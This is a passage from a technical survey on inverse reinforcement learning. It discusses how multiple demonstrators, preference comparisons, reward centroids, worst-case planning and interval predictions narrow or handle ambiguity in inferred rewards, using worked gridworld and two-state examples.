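Demonstrations from different people in the same environment can also narrow the set of candidate rewards. Each demonstrator has a stated limit on how far they fall short of the best policy, and Kim and colleagues keep only the rewards under which every demonstrator stays within their limit. Adding a demonstrator can therefore shrink the set but never enlarge it. The set is certain to shrink if the new demonstrator's limit is below α/m, where m is the number of state-action pairs that earlier demonstrators visited and α is the share of discounted time that the new demonstrator spends on other pairs.

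In the two-state example, suppose everyone starts in A, rewards are non-negative and sum to one, and totals are averages per discounted step. The true reward is then 0.5 for each action in B. The optimal expert visits two state-action pairs. A second demonstrator moves back and forth forever and spends 47.4% of its discounted time moving from B, which the expert never does. The threshold is therefore 0.474/2 = 0.237. The second demonstrator truly falls 0.213 short, so a stated limit of 0.22 is correct, and it shrinks the set because it is below the threshold. Among the rewards it excludes is the one that puts everything on staying in B, under which the second demonstrator would fall 0.9 short. The baseline rule selected this reward earlier, and the reward failed when the actions swapped effects.

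A stated limit of 0.2 would have excluded the true reward as well. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that the limits may be unknown in practice and suggest starting with loose ones and tightening them gradually.

They also prove that the demonstrators need not be individually good, as long as together they cover enough of what the best policy does. This fits their gridworld results, where each demonstrator knew one shortcut. But adding demonstrators never excludes a constant reward, because every policy does equally well under it. To exclude it, the observer needs other information, such as knowing that one demonstrator does better than another by at least a stated amount. Kim and colleagues show how to add such information as linear constraints. Each constraint rules out the rewards under which the two demonstrators do equally well, including a constant reward.

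### Asking for comparisons

People can also say which of two pieces of behaviour they prefer. Skalse and colleagues study raters whose probability of choosing each piece depends on the difference in total reward, as a noisy expert's choices depend on Q. If the pieces are complete trajectories from the same starting state, shaping adds the same amount to both, so the answers can't reveal it. Short fragments are much more informative. When comparing one step of staying in A with one step of staying in B, a rater with the true reward and λ = 1 prefers B with probability 0.73. Under the shaped reward from the first section, both steps earn 1, so the probability would be 0.5.

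Skalse and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons of trajectory fragments determine the whole reward, except on transitions that can't occur. This includes the reward's additive constant, because a single step can be compared with an empty fragment, which earns nothing.

The result depends on raters counting only the reward inside the fragment. If a rater judges a step into B by what it leads to later, the rating is closer to Q, and the ambiguity from shaping returns. The noise in raters' answers must also follow the assumed rule. Perfectly consistent raters would reveal less, since their answers would show only which total is larger, not by how much.

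### When the remaining ambiguity is harmless

Without new evidence, the observer can still ask whether the ambiguity matters for the intended use. Skalse and colleagues treat both the data, such as the expert's choice probabilities, and the result the observer wants, such as the best policy, as functions of the reward. The ambiguity is harmless if any two rewards that produce the same data also give the same result. The next table applies this test to tasks that never end, assuming that the observer knows the policy in every state and that rewards depend on the state and action.

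| Use | Optimal expert, one environment | Noisy expert, one environment | Noisy expert, environments that pass the rank test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Find the best policy there | Only if the expert takes every optimal action sometimes | Yes | Yes |
| Compare other policies there | No | Yes | Yes |
| Find the best policy elsewhere | Not in general | Only if shaping terms carry over | Yes |
| Read off what the expert values | No | No | Differences between rewards, but not their level |

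Imitation tolerates the most ambiguity in the reward. Adamczyk and colleagues even use this tolerance to speed up training by adding shaping terms. Comparing two policies is more demanding because it requires the size of the gap between their total rewards, but *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* proves that shaping preserves this gap.

Rolland and colleagues show that a reward learned from two experts transfers to a new environment exactly when every shaping term shared by the two observed environments is also a shaping term in the new one. Equivalently, watching a third expert in the new environment would teach the observer nothing more about the reward. They tested this on a 400-state gridworld with wind that the agent can't influence. No number of experts identified the reward, but after four experts in different winds, further experts added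 no information. The recovered reward gave the right policy under a new wind distribution.

They found the same in a model of corporate investment, where a firm chooses how much capital to add but can't influence its productivity. The matrix had rank 552 instead of the 799 needed to identify the reward. The condition for transfer still held for a third environment with much more volatile productivity. When they restricted the reward to a weighted sum of sales, remaining capital and new investment, behaviour determined all three weights exactly.

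Using a reward to infer what someone values tolerates the least ambiguity. From the noisy expert in the original two-state environment, an observer can conclude that moving from A is 0.9 better than staying, counting all future reward, because this is true under every reward that fits the expert's behavior. The observer still can't tell whether the expert likes being in B, dislikes being in A or enjoys moving between them.

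The answers about other environments change if the reward may also depend on the next state. In the original two-state environment, choosing "move" in A never leaves the agent in A, so the expert's behaviour gives no information about the reward for that outcome. Blocking the door makes that outcome certain. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that wherever the new transitions differ from the old ones, for any chosen value, some reward function that fits the old data gives that value as the expected reward. A guarantee for transfer therefore needs either evidence from the changed environment or a restriction on the reward, such as ruling out dependence on the next state.

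### Averaging over the feasible set

A planner may have to choose a policy even when the candidate rewards disagree about which one is best. In *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids*, Lazzati and Metelli choose the policy with the smallest average shortfall from the best achievable total, taken over the rewards that fit. The best achievable total under each reward doesn't depend on the policy chosen, and a policy's total is linear in the reward, so this policy is the best one for the average reward, or centroid.

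The feasible set is unbounded, so it has no average until the analyst bounds it. Requiring every reward to lie between −1 and 1 gives some expert policies more weight than others, as the section on priors showed. Lazzati and Metelli instead bound the values V and the gaps g. For an optimal expert, they also adjust the bound on V for each policy so that every deterministic policy gets equal weight in the original environment.

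The average of the candidate rewards, called the centroid, follows from the formula r(s,a) = V(s) − γE[V(s')] − g(s,a). The bounds on V are symmetric around zero, so V averages to zero. The gap g is zero for the expert's own actions, while for an avoided action it ranges from 0 to some limit C and averages C/2. The centroid is therefore 0 for the expert's actions and −C/2 for avoided ones, which Lazzati and Metelli rescale to 1 and 0. In states that the expert doesn't visit, their algorithm gives each of the k actions a value of 1/k. For an entropy-regularised expert, V also averages to zero, so the centroid is λ log π(a|s). For a Boltzmann-rational expert, the centroid is, up to scale, the logarithm of the ratio of each action's probability to that of the most likely action.

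These rewards restate the policy. In the noisy case, averaging over the whole set gives the same result as adopting the convention V = 0. In the two-state example, the average would have been the true reward if the bounds on V had been centred on 12.41 in state A and 13.41 in state B. The centre of the bounds therefore acts as a normalisation, and the data don't determine where to put it.

Lazzati and Metelli prove that the best policy under the centroid is also optimal under the true reward in the original environment. To test transfer, they simulated a 10 by 10 grid where the arrow actions were reversed, so that "left" moved the agent right. In the original grid, one expert with γ = 0.7 had moved right for a few steps and then stopped. In the new grid, with γ = 0.7 or 0.95, the agent repeated the expert's actions as far as it could, much like a policy built to match how often the expert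 had taken each action in each state. That response is right if the expert liked the actions themselves, but wrong if it wanted to reach a place. Lazzati and Metelli compared the policies by eye and didn't score them against a true reward, so the simulations can't show how often the method succeeds.

The centroid is easy to estimate when the expert is optimal. If the expert visits 50 states and the rarest appears in one trajectory in ten, about 70 trajectories are enough to find the centroid exactly with 95% confidence, provided each trajectory has at least as many steps as the environment has states. For a noisy expert, the errors depend on how often the expert takes its rarest action. The bound for the two-state example requires more than 180,000 trajectories to get every entry within 0.1, although an ordinary frequency estimate would need only about a thousand visits to each state.

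### How the bounds change the average

The next table shows the average reward under three ways of bounding the feasible set for the optimal two-state expert, with all rewards inside each bounded set weighted equally. The two actions then swap effects, and an agent starting in A follows the best policy for the average reward. The last column gives the agent's total under the true reward, where the best possible total is 9.

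| Bounded quantity | Average reward (A stay, A move, B stay, B move) | After the swap | True total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Values and gaps | 0, 1, 1, 0 (rescaled) | Remains in A | 0 |
| Length of the reward vector | −0.19, −0.08, 0.37, −0.11 | Alternates between A and B | 4.7 |
| Length, with state-only rewards | −0.30, −0.30, 0.30, 0.30 | Goes to B and remains there | 9 |

The expert's behaviour is the same in all three rows. The last row does best because its assumption about the reward is true here, not because its average is more neutral. If the expert had wanted to choose "move" in A and "stay" in B for their own sake, the first row would have been right.

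Lazzati and Metelli don't claim that experts' rewards come from their distribution. They describe it as a mathematical tool for giving policies equal weight.

### Planning for the worst reward

A cautious planner can instead choose the policy whose largest possible shortfall is smallest. In the three-room example, rewards depend only on the state and lie between 0 and 1, and the expert always goes right. If someone locks room 3, an agent has to settle in room 1 or room 2. Among the rewards that fit the expert's behavior, settling in room 2 could fall short by as much as 0.9 per step, and settling in room 1 by as much as 1.

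Settling in room 2 therefore risks losing 0.9 per step, and settling in room 1 risks losing 1. The cautious plan is to settle in room 1 with probability 0.47 and in room 2 otherwise. Its expected loss is at most 0.47 per step, whichever reward is true. Averaging uniformly over the same set gives 0.36, 0.38 and 0.75 for the three rooms, so a planner who uses the average always picks room 2, because its average is 0.02 higher than room 1's.

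If the true rewards are 0.5, 0 and 1, as before, the average plan loses 0.5 per step and the cautious plan loses 0.26. If they are 0, 0.5 and 1, the average plan loses nothing and the cautious plan loses 0.24. The cautious plan limits the loss here but gives up reward when the average happens to be right.

Worst-case planning also depends on the bounds, because without them the possible loss is infinite for every policy. Lazzati and Metelli add that the worst-case plan can be overly conservative, and that it is generally hard to compute because finding the worst reward means maximising a convex function. The average plan requires solving only one ordinary planning problem once the centroid is available.

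### Reporting an interval instead of a plan

Economists who want a prediction can report every answer consistent with the data. Kalouptsidi and colleagues (2026) study changes in the environment or the rewards by considering every reward that fits the observed choices and any further restrictions the analyst is willing to defend. Each reward implies a response to the change. If the quantity of interest is a single number that varies continuously with the reward, such as the average gain from a subsidy, its possible values form an interval. They find the ends of the interval by minimising and maximising that number over these rewards, which standard software can do even for large problems. They also provide confidence sets for cases where the choice probabilities are estimated.

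At the blocked door, the log-odds of choosing "move" at A equal 9 + 9·(r(A,stay) − r(B,stay)), so without a restriction on that difference the probability of moving could take any value between 0 and 1. If the observer knows that staying in B earns between 0.8 and 1.2 more than staying in A, the probability lies between 0.14 and 0.86. Narrowing the reward range to 0.95 to 1.05 narrows the probability range to 0.39 to 0.61. A small uncertainty about the reward therefore produces a large uncertainty about behaviour, which a single prediction from an anchor action would hide.

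Restrictions such as non-negative costs, or profits that rise with demand, narrow the interval but rarely reduce it to a point. Kalouptsidi and colleagues find that even mild restrictions give informative answers in their example of a firm that enters and leaves a market. They also find that the data can reject some common assumptions, such as a scrap value of zero. The ranking of export subsidies described earlier came from the same method.

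Kalouptsidi and colleagues also prove that the possible responses form a connected set. Its dimension is the number of independent facts still missing, and it equals the rank of a matrix that the analyst can compute before estimating any reward. If the change affects only one parameter, such as the entry cost, the dimension is at most one. The dimension is also one for the blocked door, even though the data leave two numbers free. One more measurement, of how much better it is to stay in B than in A, would therefore determine the prediction.
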